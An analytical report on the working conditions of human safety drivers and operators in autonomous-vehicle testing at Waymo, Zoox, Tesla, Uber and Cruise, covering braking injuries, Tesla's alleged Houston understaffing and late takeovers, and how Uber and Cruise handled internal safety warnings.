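BGR reports that both companies responded to TechCrunch's findings. Waymo called safety its main priority and pointed to the tens of millions of miles its vehicles have driven with human operators. Zoox said that it took injuries to workers seriously and that hard braking is sometimes necessary. It also said the number of injuries was minimal compared with the millions of miles its test fleet had driven, a claim that can't be judged without an injury rate.

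### Which injuries employers report

Since 2016, OSHA has collected yearly injury and illness summaries from certain workplaces, depending on their size and industry. According to OSHA's *2024 Work Related Injury and Illness Summary*, each summary lists the workplace's address, average number of employees, hours worked, number of cases and days lost. It does not describe the individual cases.

Injury descriptions come from more detailed forms, which OSHA began collecting in 2024. A workplace must submit them if it has at least 100 employees and belongs to a listed industry, according to OSHA's *Injury Tracking Application* page. Zoox's San Francisco site had 78 employees, according to FastDOL's *ZOOX INC*, and one of its sites in Foster City, California, had 12. Under that rule, injuries at sites this small would add to the yearly count, but the public would not learn whether hard braking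 had caused them. This is one reason to treat 24 as a minimum.

Injury records leave out many minor injuries, so they are a poor guide to how often drivers finish a shift in pain. An employer has to record a work injury if it leads to time off, restricted duties, a transfer to another job, loss of consciousness or medical treatment beyond first aid, or if a doctor diagnoses a significant injury. An employer would not normally have to record a neck ache that lasts all evening if the driver takes a painkiller and drives again the next day.

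Waymo's own injury figures are misleading on this subject because contractors file separately. FastDOL shows a Waymo workplace with 438 employees and a rate of 0.9 recordable cases per 100 full-time workers, 2.5 below the industry figure. That rate excludes the drivers who were hurt, because Transdev employs them and reports their injuries.

Developers report crashes to NHTSA through a separate system. In January 2025, a car ran into the back of a Zoox Highlander at a stop sign in Las Vegas, and the operator reported neck pain a few hours later, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The operator had been driving manually, so the automated driving system was not to blame. The delay is still relevant to hard braking because it shows that drivers can work for hours before realizing they are hurt.

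### Working out the injury rate

Gizmodo reports that injuries rose significantly as the companies, Waymo in particular, expanded into new cities and drove more test miles. More driving produces more injuries even if the cars get no rougher. OSHA corrects for this by dividing the number of cases by the hours that employees worked:

Injury rate = (number of cases × 200,000) ÷ hours worked

A hundred people working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks work 200,000 hours, so the result is the number of cases per 100 full-time workers per year.

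If Transdev's Waymo drivers worked 2 million hours in 2025, the equivalent of 1,000 full-time jobs, their 11 injuries would give a rate of 1.1 per 100 full-time workers (11 × 200,000 ÷ 2,000,000). If they worked only 500,000 hours, the rate would be 4.4. Both hour totals are assumptions, so these rates illustrate the method and are not estimates of Waymo's safety.

The table gives Zoox's rate of cases that led to time off, restricted duties or a transfer. This rate excludes injuries that only needed treatment.

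| Workplace or industry | Employees | Cases per 100 full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| Zoox, one Foster City site, 2024 | 12 | 18.37 |
| Zoox, Las Vegas | 159 | 7.0 |
| Zoox, San Francisco | 78 | 4.13 |
| Waymo's own employees, one site | 438 | 0.7 |
| Taxi services, median of 36 workplaces | n/a | 3.19 |
| Other passenger transport, average | n/a | 2.5 |
| All US industries, average | n/a | about 1.7 |

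The figures for Foster City, taxis and all industries come from OSHA Lookup's *Zoox 385 FCB*, and the others from FastDOL, which does not give the year. According to OSHA Lookup, high-risk industries such as courier work and warehousing routinely exceed 5.

Foster City's high rate is based on only two injuries in 21,771 hours of work, which together led to 22 lost days. One fewer injury would have halved the rate to 9.2, which illustrates why OSHA's *Establishment Specific Injury and Illness Data* page warns against calling the workplaces with the highest rates the most dangerous.

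The injury rate in Las Vegas is harder to attribute to chance than the one in San Francisco. A rate of 7.0 among 159 employees means about ten or eleven cases, if most of the employees worked full time. A workplace of that size with the median injury rate for taxi companies would average about five cases a year and have ten or more by chance in only about one year in 40. San Francisco's rate represents about three cases, too few to distinguish it from an ordinary taxi company.

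Workers at Zoox's sites are therefore probably injured more often than those at a typical taxi firm, but these rates do not establish that hard braking is the reason. They include injuries from every cause, such as a technician hurting their back while lifting a battery, and the filings do not separate safety drivers from mechanics or other staff.

Waymo's 11 cases are mainly braking injuries, while the taxi figure also includes crashes, falls and assaults, so a Waymo rate of 1.1 would not necessarily mean that safety drivers face less risk than taxi drivers, whose rate is 3.19. If safety drivers also face the usual risks of driving for a living, hard braking would increase their total risk by about a third.

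By the same formula, Zoox's comparison with millions of miles is less reassuring. If test cars average 20 mph, a million miles takes 50,000 hours, a year's work for 25 full-time drivers. One injury per million miles would then be a rate of 4, higher than the taxi median. If the drivers spent half their paid time away from the wheel, the rate would fall to 2. Zoox could resolve this by publishing its drivers' injuries and hours together.

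### Pain, fear and supervision

The injury records show that test cars hurt some of their drivers, a few of them badly. The claim that pain or the fear of another jolt makes drivers supervise less well is an inference, because OSHA collects data on injuries and lost days but not on how closely drivers watch the road.

The evidence linking hard braking to reduced attention is indirect. Ryan Kelley, the former Uber operator, complained of both but did not say that one caused the other. Fox and Martelaro linked physical discomfort from a badly placed shuttle display to worse performance, but in using a touchscreen rather than spotting hazards.

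A crash in Los Angeles in May 2024 is limited evidence that a hurt driver can still respond well in an emergency. Shortly before 1 a.m., a car traveling at about 86 mph hit a Waymo from behind on a freeway. The test driver took manual control and stopped on the shoulder, according to The Machine Record's *A speeding car struck a Waymo vehicle in autonomous mode from behind*. The driver later reported back pain and went to a medical facility by ambulance. Pain could matter more when a driver has to supervise a car on a quiet street for six hours.

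Chu and colleagues suggested that the drivers in China stayed alert partly because a mistake could injure them. Fear could also help a Zoox driver stay alert, since someone who expects the car to brake at any moment is unlikely to fall asleep. But a driver who is bracing for a jolt may pay more attention to the car and less to the crosswalk, and staying tense for hours is tiring.

False alarms could also do harm by teaching drivers to distrust the car's braking. Suppose a car has braked for nothing 20 times and now brakes hard with a truck close behind. The driver sees a clear road and presses the accelerator to avoid being hit. This is sensible if the car is wrong again, but if it has detected a pedestrian whom the driver missed, the driver has overridden a correct decision. A driver might instead take over early at every spot where the car tends to brake. That would protect their neck,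 but engineers would see a series of cautious takeovers and might not notice the braking fault.

Long absences cause a more predictable problem, because it can take a driver many months to get to know a car. When an experienced driver is away for 175 days, someone who may know the car less well has to supervise it, and the injured driver returns to software that has changed.

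## Tesla: late takeovers and 38 operators to one manager

The most detailed complaint about testing at Tesla comes from Javier Medrano, who ran the company's road tests in Houston until it dismissed him on May 1, 2025. In July 2026 he sued Tesla in federal court, alleging that it had left him alone in charge of 38 test operators and fired him for warning that this was dangerous. Some news reports say his lawsuit also alleges that Tesla trains operators to delay takeovers until the last moment, but that allegation appears to come from people who spoke to reporters in 2024.

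The operators were testing Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's automated driving software. Tesla also offers customers a version they must supervise. Medrano left almost a year before Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Houston in April 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla self-driving manager describes scary conditions in robotaxi testing*, though some reports call his cars robotaxis.

### Medrano's allegations

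The Independent, a British news outlet, reviewed the complaint, interviewed Medrano, and published the details in its Spanish edition as *Probadores de autos autónomos de Tesla habrían estado tan saturados que comprometían*. Medrano joined Tesla in October 2023 and says he became the only operations manager for its Houston tests eight months later. In late May 2024, the director of Tesla's Autopilot department told managers in a chat message that he wanted about one lead for every 15 drivers. A few months later, according to the complaint, the director expanded the Houston team from 15 operators to 38, who worked around the clock in three shifts with Medrano still the only manager.

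According to Engadget's *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'*, Medrano's duties were to audit clips of the operators' driving, go on weekly ride-alongs to watch operators work in the test cars, manage safety incidents and be on call for much of the week. He says much of this work went undone because he had nobody to share it with, whereas other test cities had several leads per shift.

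In February 2025, Medrano told the director that the expansion had undermined safety oversight and exhausted him. The director allegedly replied that Medrano's latest performance rating, 2.5 out of 5, was unacceptable and that another low one would put him on a formal improvement plan. When Medrano raised the effect on his sleep and eating, the director allegedly answered, "I don't get the impression you're drowning." At the end of March, Medrano asked for at least a week off. CleanTechnica's *Fired Tesla Robotaxi Supervisor Files Suit In Houston* (2026) quotes his message: "This is officially my S.O.S signal."

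Days later, on March 30, one of the test cars was in a crash, and its operator called Medrano at 2:05 a.m. He says he took the call while asleep, laughed, and gave her unsafe guidance. She later described him as surprisingly "chill". She stayed at the scene for an hour, during which an allegedly impaired person approached her.

The next day, Medrano told Tesla's human resources department that he had no memory of the call. He says a representative told him to set his phone to "Do Not Disturb" during test shifts if he did not want calls. Shifts ran around the clock, so if he had done this, an operator who crashed would have had no manager to call.

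In April, Tesla gave Medrano's job to a subordinate he had been recommending for promotion. It fired him on May 1, and the director allegedly blamed him for not delegating better. According to the complaint, Tesla also withdrew a stock award a week before it would have vested, and flew in two team leads from Dallas to help his successor. Medrano now works for a rival electric vehicle company. He is seeking his old job, lost pay, the value of the stock award and compensation for distress.

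Tesla did not respond to requests for comment from The Independent or Electrek. BGR's *New Lawsuit From Tesla Manager Calls Self-Driving EVs 'Rolling Hazards'* dates the pretrial conference November 19, 2026, when the judge and parties would discuss whether and how the case should proceed. No news outlet appears to have reported the outcome or any formal answer from Tesla, so these claims are still one side's account.

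### Whose 80 hours, and what kind of crash?

News reports of the lawsuit disagree about who worked 60 to 80 hours a week. Electrek writes that the test drivers did, on average. Independent en Español and SlashGear's *Ex-Tesla Manager Labels Self-Driving Car Tests 'Highly Dangerous' In New Lawsuit* say those were Medrano's own hours. This is much more plausible, because CleanTechnica describes eight-hour shifts, and an operator would have needed ten of them a week to reach 80 hours. The difference matters because exhausted operators would have been a far more direct danger on the road than an exhausted manager.

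Sources give at least three versions of the crash. Independent en Español describes a collision with a member of the driving public, which means another motorist. BGR reports that another vehicle sideswiped the test car. Electrek reports that the test car hit a member of the public, which sounds like a pedestrian. OECD's *Tesla Manager Alleges Unsafe AI Oversight in Self-Driving Vehicle Testing* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, also describes the car hitting a person and classifies the event as physical harm.

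The most likely explanation is that someone dropped the word "driving" from "driving public", which turned a collision between two cars into a collision with a person. None of the news articles describes an injury.

If another driver sideswiped the test car, a second manager in Houston probably would not have prevented it. Engadget attributes the crash to understaffing, but the harm Medrano describes came afterward, when he gave bad advice and the operator spent an hour at an unsafe scene in the middle of the night. The incident is therefore evidence about how Tesla supported an operator in an emergency, not about how well she had been watching the road.

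### How much work is 38 operators?

Electrek and SlashGear both describe 38 vehicles running around the clock, which would take about 160 operators working 40 hours a week (38 × 168 ÷ 40). Medrano had 38 operators, who could work a total of 1,520 hours a week, so he was probably responsible for only about nine moving cars at any one time.

That was still too much for one person. A manager who works 40 hours is on duty for 24% of a 168-hour week. Even at 80 hours, the top of the range in the complaint, Medrano would have been on duty for only 48%. The rest of the time, operators who needed a manager had to phone someone who was off duty and might be asleep.

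If the manager had spent an hour a week riding along with each of the 38 operators, he would have had two hours of a normal 40-hour week left for everything else. If the three shifts were equally large, about 13 of the ride-alongs would have been at night, so he would have had to work both days and nights every week.

Auditing clips also takes time. If each of the 38 operators drove 30 hours a week, the low end of what Tesla now advertises in Austin, the team would produce 1,140 hours of driving a week. Watching 1% of it would take more than 11 hours.

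The table compares this workload with those for the original team of 15 and for a team of 38 with three managers, the number of managers Tesla allegedly had in Houston after it fired Medrano. It assumes that managers work 40 hours a week with no overlap in their hours.

| Weekly workload | 15 operators, one manager | 38 operators, one manager | 38 operators, three managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ride-alongs, hours per manager | 15 | 38 | 12.7 |
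| Watching 1% of the driving, hours per manager | 4.5 | 11.4 | 3.8 |
| Both tasks, hours per manager | 19.5 | 49.4 | 16.5 |
| Share of the week with a manager on duty | 24% | 24% | 71% |

"Weekly ride-alongs" could also mean one ride-along a week, with a different operator each time. That would have taken Medrano only an hour a week, making his workload more manageable, but each operator would have worked beside him only once every 38 weeks and had very little direct supervision.

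The table also shows a weakness in the 15-to-1 baseline. One manager with 15 operators has a reasonable amount of routine work, but if those operators drive day and night, the manager still has to answer the phone at 2 a.m. Keeping someone on duty at all times takes at least 4.2 full-time managers, however small the team is. With three managers, Tesla could at least have rotated on-call duty so each slept undisturbed two weeks out of three.

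Having fewer operators per supervisor does not guarantee good oversight. Uber had about one supervisor for every 16 operators in Tempe, close to Tesla's baseline, but its managers rarely looked at the cabin video.

### How believable is Medrano's account?

CleanTechnica doubts parts of the story. It finds it odd that anyone would admit in a court filing to answering calls while asleep, and points out that people very rarely sue in federal court without a lawyer, as Medrano has done.

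The admission is plausible, because people do sometimes answer a phone in the middle of the night and forget it by morning. The operator had also reported how Medrano sounded on the call, so Medrano could hardly leave it out. But he had an incentive to say he was asleep, because that is a better excuse than carelessness.

The lack of a lawyer may help explain some overstatement in the complaint, but it isn't evidence that the facts are wrong. The complaint calls a ratio of 15 drivers to one lead a mandatory safety baseline, and CleanTechnica repeats it as a maximum in company policy. The chat message behind the claim, at least as Independent en Español quotes it, only expressed a wish for about that ratio. It may have been a staffing target rather than a safety limit.

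Tesla could also argue that it was unhappy with Medrano's work before he complained in February, since the director responded to the complaint by citing an existing low rating. Medrano could reply that nobody could have earned a good rating with that workload. Whether the dismissal was illegal retaliation depends on whistleblower law, but even if Tesla had a lawful reason to fire him, it could still have had too few managers in Houston.

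The two team leads from Dallas are Medrano's best evidence on staffing. If Tesla needed three people for a job it had criticized one person for failing to do, it will struggle to argue that one was enough. That evidence is weaker if the team leads came only for a short handover. Tesla should be able to settle much of this from its own records, including the chat message, Medrano's emails and the staffing lists for Houston and other cities.

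### Holding back until the last moment

SlashGear attributes the allegation about late takeovers to Medrano's lawsuit, but Independent en Español attributes it to a 2024 Business Insider report on a Tesla test program called Project Rodeo. The Independent reviewed the complaint, so its attribution is more reliable, and the lawsuit should not count as independent confirmation of Business Insider's report.

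Both stories concern the same program. According to The Next Web's *Tesla whistleblower describes dangerous understaffing while testing Full Self-Driving in Houston*, Medrano's operators belonged to the Rodeo team, whose drivers deliberately put cars in dangerous situations and intervened only at the last possible moment.

In its summary of the 2024 report, The Drive describes test cars running red lights, ignoring stop signs, crossing double yellow lines and speeding on public roads. When drivers took over because a situation had become uncomfortable, supervisors would say they had done it too soon. Tesla had a specific "critical intervention" role for drivers whose job was to wait before taking over, but drivers in other roles also felt pressure to let risky situations continue, and sometimes to create them.

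A former Autopilot engineer explained the purpose of late takeovers: "If you keep intervening too early, we don't really get to the exact moment" when the cause of a fault becomes clear. A late takeover can show, for example, whether a car failed to recognize a red light or was just going to brake late. Engineers can then use the recording to check whether the next version still has the fault.

This is a benefit, but Tesla has other ways to collect examples of failures. Carrier Management (2026) describes an office in Utah where hundreds of workers review video from Teslas using FSD, label good and bad driving, and report problems to engineers. Nine former labelers and a former Tesla engineer gave interviews for the article. Some clips showed cars hitting cats, dogs or deer, sometimes without braking first, and the workers occasionally saw near misses with children playing in the street.

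Tesla already sees so many failures from customers' cars that it probably gains less from asking a paid driver to wait another second before taking over. Waiting is more useful with software that customers do not have yet, because only test drivers can show how it fails. But it is also most dangerous then, because drivers know least about how a new version will behave.

The allegation is fairly credible, because drivers described the practice and an engineer gave a technical reason for it. The instructions Houston operators had in 2025, after the report came out, are less clear. Some of the companies in China also asked drivers to hold back from taking over, but if Tesla's drivers felt pressure to create risky situations as well, Tesla went further.

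The late takeovers also complicate Medrano's case for more managers, because extra managers make testing safer only if they support drivers who intervene early. A manager who audits clips can stop a driver from waiting too long to take over, but the supervisors in the 2024 report criticized drivers for not waiting long enough. If managers in Houston applied the same standard, more audits would have led to later takeovers.

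### What a second of waiting costs

A car at 40 mph travels 59 feet, or about 18 meters, in one second. A one-second delay in braking affects a crash more than that distance suggests, because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few meters before it stops.

Suppose a car is traveling at 40 mph toward a stationary obstacle, and the driver can only just stop in time by braking firmly now. On a dry road, firm braking might slow the car by 7 meters per second every second, so stopping takes about 23 meters. If the driver waits one second, the car travels 18 of those meters before braking starts and hits the obstacle at 35 mph.

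As long as the car has not reached the obstacle before the driver brakes, the general formula is:

Impact speed = √(2 × deceleration × initial speed × delay)

| Initial speed | Distance traveled in one second | Impact after a 0.25-second delay | Impact after a 0.5-second delay | Impact after a one-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 37 ft (11 m) | 14 mph | 20 mph | 25 mph |
| 40 mph | 59 ft (18 m) | 18 mph | 25 mph | 35 mph |
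| 65 mph | 95 ft (29 m) | 23 mph | 32 mph | 45 mph |

At 25 mph, the car reaches the obstacle before the second is over, so it does not slow down at all.

These delays add to a person's normal reaction time. A driver who waits until the last possible moment to brake has to estimate the distance, the car's braking and their own reaction time while the car is moving. Braking half a second too late at 40 mph means hitting something at 25 mph, whereas a driver who plans to brake two seconds early can make the same mistake and still stop with room to spare.

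A tired driver also has to take over earlier to be safe. Reactions slow the longer a car drives itself, so a driver who has learned at the start of a shift how long it is safe to wait may wait too long several hours later. Telling drivers to hold back is particularly risky on night shifts like those in Houston.

Waiting to take over makes sense only if the car might still respond. SlashGear reports that in March 2026 NHTSA escalated an investigation into 3.2 million vehicles with FSD because of possible detection failures in certain situations and environments. The agency linked these failures to several crashes, including a fatal one. If the software has not detected an obstacle, giving it another second to brake records the failure more clearly but does not help the operator avoid a crash.

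Some late takeovers are much less dangerous than others. If a car hesitates too long at an empty intersection, the operator can usually let it continue and see what it does. Tesla could limit late takeovers to a list of such situations, at low speeds and with nobody nearby, and test the rest on a closed track with dummies. This approach would miss some rare failures that happen only in real traffic, but it would expose far fewer people to risk.

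### Safety monitors in Tesla's robotaxis

When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it put an employee called a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. The monitor cannot reach the brake pedal and has to use other controls to stop the car. If using them takes half a second longer than pressing a pedal, a car traveling at 25 mph that would have stopped just short of an obstacle would instead hit it at 20 mph.

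Fortune (2025) quotes a July 14, 2025, post by Joe Tegtmeyer, a passenger who called his 42-minute ride almost perfect but said that the safety driver had stepped in at a railroad crossing. One intervention every 42 minutes would mean about 11 in an eight-hour shift, but a single ride is far too little evidence for a rate. A passenger also sees only one trip, so we can learn little from posts like this about how long safety drivers work or how tired they get. The shifts that Tesla advertises for safety operators in Austin may or may not apply to staff who ride with passengers.

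The Next Web states that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin crash four times more often than human drivers, but it does not explain the calculation. For rides with a monitor on board, a crash rate measures the car and the monitor together. It does not show how often the software would have crashed without a monitor, or how many crashes happened because a monitor in the passenger seat could not stop the car in time.

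Tesla also employs remote assistance operators. In a March 26, 2026 letter to Senator Ed Markey, who was investigating how self-driving companies use such workers, Tesla said that its operators may temporarily take direct control of a vehicle in rare cases. According to eWeek's *Not So Autonomous*, Tesla called this the "final escalation maneuver", used after every other available intervention has failed. A remote takeover could rescue a car stuck at an intersection, but it is too slow for a car that needs to brake within a second.

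Electrek describes the Houston robotaxi service as driverless. Without a monitor in the car, passengers depend more on remote staff, much as Medrano's operators depended on him after a crash. Tesla would then need enough remote staff on duty at 2 a.m. that no one has to be woken for an emergency call.

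## How written safety warnings were handled at Uber and Cruise

Medrano says that when he complained about staffing in Houston, his director responded by criticizing his performance. Others had already raised similar concerns about test programs, in an email that an Uber manager sent five days before the Tempe crash and in an anonymous 2022 letter about Cruise. There is no evidence that either writer had worked as a safety driver. But both complained that their companies did not follow up on reported incidents, and safety drivers depend on that follow-up when they report a fault.

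### From the driver's seat to the engineer

When a test car does something odd, the safety driver says so aloud or makes a note. This report goes into an event log with the car's video and sensor data. An analyst sorts the entries by urgency, a step called triage, and opens a ticket that assigns the problem to a team of engineers. The engineers look for the cause, change the software and test the new version. Someone should then tell the driver the outcome.

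Under Cruise's published procedure from 2018, the driver, who had to keep both hands on the wheel, spoke while the second tester recorded the data. TechRadar reported that once staff found the cause of a disengagement, Cruise taught new and current testers to look out for similar situations until it could upgrade the software.

Teaching the other testers is the most useful part of this procedure, because a repair may take months but a warning can reach the next crew within a day. Teaching them also shows the tester who reported the fault that somebody used the report. However, the analysis started with a disengagement, so if a car hesitated strangely and then drove on, the second tester's note might be the only sign that anything had gone wrong.

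A report can get lost at every stage:

| Stage | What should happen | How the report can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Remark or note | The driver describes what the car did and why it was worrying | The driver is alone and busy, or keeps a vague suspicion private |
| Event log | Staff can match the note to video and sensor data | The note is too short to explain the problem, or the data is incomplete |
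| Triage | An analyst decides how urgent the problem is | The report stays in the queue, or the analyst dismisses it as normal |
| Engineering ticket | Engineers find the cause | They cannot reproduce the fault |
| Fix | A new version corrects the fault on the road | Other work takes priority, or the fix fails outside the simulator |
| Reply | Someone tells the driver the outcome | Nobody has this task, or the message stops at a contractor |

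At Uber, triage analysts reviewed the incidents that operators flagged, according to Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022). The tablet that replaced the second operator's written notes was quick to use, but a tap conveys little about why the operator was worried, so the analyst has to work that out from the recordings.

A report may lead to nothing even if it reaches the right person. A company ignores a warning if nobody with the power to act on it assesses it, and rejects a warning if someone with that power considers the evidence and decides not to act. Rejecting a warning can be a serious mistake, but other people can at least challenge the reason for it.

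### Robbie Miller's email

On March 13, 2018, Robbie Miller sent an 890-word email to Eric Meyhofer, the head of Uber's self-driving unit, Jon Thomason, its vice president of software, and five other executives and lawyers. Miller was a manager in testing operations who worked on Uber's self-driving trucks and was about to leave for another job. The Information published the email in December 2018.

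Miller wrote that Uber's cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of poor behavior by the operator or the technology. A car had suffered damage nearly every other day in February, and the fleet was hitting something every 15,000 miles, about as far as a typical American drives in a year. Operators had to take control every one to three miles, according to Smart Cities Dive.

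The damage figures are roughly consistent. Wired reports that Uber boasted of driving 84,000 miles a week in late 2017. At that pace, one collision every 15,000 miles would mean about 22 collisions in February, while one damaged car every other day would mean about 14 damaged cars. Some collisions may have caused no damage, or the fleet may have driven less that month. The figures do not show how many collisions were serious.

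The takeover figure is harder to reconcile with the former Tempe operator's statement that an hour or two could pass without a takeover. Both may be right, because the figure is an average for the whole fleet and takeover rates can vary widely between routes. If so, executives who looked only at the average would have overestimated how much some operators had to do.

Miller also complained that Uber rarely dismissed operators for repeated poor driving and that several seemed badly trained or vetted. Uber's records on phone use, a separate offense, partly support the complaint about discipline, since the company kept half of the 18 operators it caught using their phones. But it dismissed Ryan Kelley over a disputed stop sign, so its discipline may have been inconsistent rather than always lenient.

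Some of Miller's complaints were about earlier warnings. In November 2017, an Uber car nearly caused a crash, and Miller wrote a report urging the team to investigate. According to Packt Hub, he was told that "incidents like that happen all of the time". In another incident, a car drove along a sidewalk for several meters. Miller said that Uber essentially ignored this until he spoke up, and that Waymo, his former employer, might have grounded its whole fleet for weeks.

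He proposed putting two people in every car, one to watch the road and the other to monitor the software and log its mistakes. He wanted everyone on the project, including safety drivers, to be able to ground the fleet, and he wanted more staff to have access to the incident database. He suspected that Uber could cut its fleet by 85% without slowing development.

In Tempe, such a cut would have left six of the 40 cars. Running them with two operators each would have taken 12 people at a time, compared with 40 for the full fleet with one operator each. If the rate of damage per mile had stayed the same, the fleet would have damaged a car about every 13 days instead of every other day. Uber would have collected fewer examples of rare situations, but its cars were already mostly repeating the same loop.

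Uber could also have restored the second operator quickly. On the night of the crash, it probably had nearly enough operators on duty to put two in each car. Two operators whom Uber had fired for taking photos with their phones told Wired they would not have done so with a colleague beside them. They had a reason to blame the one-operator policy, but their explanation is plausible.

The executives reportedly did not reply to Miller. His superior told him the team would look into the issue, Gizmodo reports. The Information confirmed the email's claims with 15 former and five current Uber employees. Corbett (2018), in the Fortune article *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*, reports that Uber acknowledged an internal safety review had covered the information in the email. The Information's sources said this review followed the crash. In a statement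 to reporters, Uber said it was focused on returning to the road safely, and did not dispute any of Miller's specific claims.

The people with the most power to act did not answer Miller's email in the five days before the crash. But that is a short time, his superior had promised a review, and there is no sign that anyone had considered his proposals and rejected them, so "ignored" is too strong a word for how Uber treated the email. It better describes how Uber treated the earlier incidents, if Miller's account is accurate. Someone did respond to his November report, but only by saying that such incidents happen all the time, which does not amount to an investigation.

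Uber allowed some kinds of feedback. Staff in Tempe discussed the cars at regular debriefs, and a supervisor told Wired that Vasquez would walk up to her manager's desk with observations and suggestions. Observations about a car give engineers something to fix, but Miller wanted executives to reduce testing at a time when, according to former employees, company leaders were demanding that operators "crush miles". Jonathan Barentine, who oversaw operator training in Tempe, said his training colleagues were also very uneasy about the switch to solo operators.

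After the crash, Uber put two people back in each car and let any employee ask for testing to stop. This suggests that at least those two proposals were practical, although Uber may have adopted them because of the crash rather than the email.

### The anonymous letter about Cruise

On May 19, 2022, the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services in the state, received a letter in its whistleblower inbox. Two weeks later, the commission approved Cruise's application to carry passengers in San Francisco without a safety driver. The commission's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) limited the service to certain streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

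A letter writer who claimed to be a Cruise employee described a "very chaotic environment". One documented safety concern had gone unaddressed for six months, according to Automotive News' *Cruise accused of 'chaotic' safety culture by alleged whistleblower* (2022). The writer had expected the process to take days but came to believe the report "would remain in triage indefinitely". The letter also accused Cruise of hiding information about crashes from employees who worked on critical safety systems.

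The writer said Cruise's cars regularly got stuck, alone or in groups, and blocked traffic. Sometimes remote staff could not move them and Cruise had to tow them. The writer believed employees generally did not think the company was ready to launch, but were afraid to admit it because of what leaders and investors expected. Yet Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, encouraged staff to share safety concerns, and the office had signs explaining how.

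Smart Cities Dive reports that the Wall Street Journal saw the letter but could not verify that the writer worked at Cruise. The writer had offered to help the commission confirm their identity and employment, but the commission did not say whether it had confirmed them. According to *Tipster Claims Cruise Self-Driving Taxis Launched Too Soon, Still Have Big Problems* (Stumpf, 2022), a Reddit user made similar claims in a June 30 post and said that the commission had not replied to a letter sent in May. The user was probably the same person, so the post does not corroborate the letter.

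On June 28, nearly six weeks after the letter arrived, several Cruise cars gathered at an intersection and blocked traffic until employees removed them. This supports the claim about stuck cars and makes it more likely that the writer had inside knowledge, but it does not confirm the six-month delay or the fear of speaking up.

Cruise responded that it had a transparent relationship with regulators and that several government agencies tracked its safety record. A spokesman also cited an April 2022 survey of more than 2,000 employees, in which 94% of respondents agreed that "Safety is a top priority here". This is some evidence against the writer's broadest criticism. But an employee could agree with it and still have a report stuck in triage, or think the cars were not ready. If staff were afraid to admit their doubts, some may also have been afraid to express them in a company survey.

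The commission said in July that it was looking into the concerns. It did not say whether its commissioners had known about the letter when they voted. If they had not, the commission had a reporting problem of its own, because the warning had not reached the people making the decision.

If the letter is accurate, Cruise left the safety report in triage for six months without a decision, so it ignored the concern rather than rejecting it on its merits. The letter's writer is unidentified, which makes it much weaker evidence than Miller's email, whose claims 20 other employees supported.

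### What Cruise's staff knew in October 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated how Cruise dealt with regulators after the crash, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the commission.

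At least one contractor Cruise sent to the scene had some understanding that the car had dragged the victim. He saw blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car finally stopped, and took more than 100 photos and videos. Instead of posting them in the usual chat channel, he brought his phone to a Cruise facility as instructed. He believed the instruction was meant to protect the victim's privacy. The images were in the company's incident database by 2:23 a.m. More than 100 employees opened the database from 5:11 a.m. onward, but Quinn Emanuel could not tell whether any of them looked at those photos.

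Cruise also had a 45-second video showing the dragging by 2:14 a.m. Its system did not notify anyone until 6:28 a.m., when it had finished processing the rest of the car's data.

The first companywide warning came from Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, who studied data from the remote assistance center. At 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the crash, he wrote in a chat channel with 77 employees that the car had moved forward again. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian had been underneath it, and Wood said he believed so. Before sunrise, another engineer messaged Wood to make sure he would raise this at a crisis meeting attended by more than 100 people.

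Engineers were therefore willing to report bad news, at least in an emergency, and senior leaders knew by early morning that the car had dragged the pedestrian. But some of the people who had to inform outsiders didn't know. A government affairs executive was unaware of the dragging when meeting an adviser to the mayor. The paralegal who wrote the first crash report for NHTSA didn't know about it either, and left it out.

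A week later, the paralegal asked colleagues for updates on the crash, particularly on the pedestrian. One who had no news of her medical condition replied, "Unfortunately no". The paralegal took this to mean that there were no updates on the crash either, and told NHTSA so. He had used the reporting process and received a prompt reply, but it did not include the most important fact.

Some Cruise employees worried that regulators had not understood what happened, because the video kept freezing during the meetings, but nobody acted on this concern. Staff also suggested that a smaller crisis team continue to meet. The chief legal officer supported the idea, but nobody took responsibility for it, and Cruise never carried it out.

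The clearest example of managers considering and rejecting a warning came at 12:40 p.m. on October 3, when the safety and engineering teams asked whether Cruise should ground the fleet until it had improved how its cars detected people close to or underneath them. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided there was not enough data to justify this, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare "edge case".

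Their best argument was that this was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles. But those miles are weak evidence about what a car does after hitting someone, because that had happened only once, and the software misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact and the car drove on. Vogt also knew that the cars could travel up to 100 feet while looking for a place to pull over, so another victim might have been dragged much farther.

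Cruise paused driverless service everywhere after California suspended its driverless permit on October 24. It then recalled the software on 950 vehicles and developed an update that would have kept the car stationary after the collision. Grounding the fleet on October 3 would have been safer, but the engineers at least got a decision and a reason for it.

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, so its account of what staff wrote that day is well supported. The firm did not assess Cruise's safety processes, so its report neither confirms nor refutes the 2022 letter. The firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the report leaves out GM's internal discussions.

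The report also has the least evidence from frontline workers. The firm could not interview four other contractors who were at the scene, or two remote assistance operators who had apparently seen the crash or the car pulling over. Some workers declined to talk after Cruise laid them off. A company that wants to learn from a crash should interview such workers before it cuts their jobs.

### When nobody replies

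When reports go unanswered, later crews have to deal with the same fault, and drivers may stop reporting. The driver in China whose car kept failing at one intersection felt ignored. A hostile reply, such as the one Medrano describes, could also discourage drivers from reporting.

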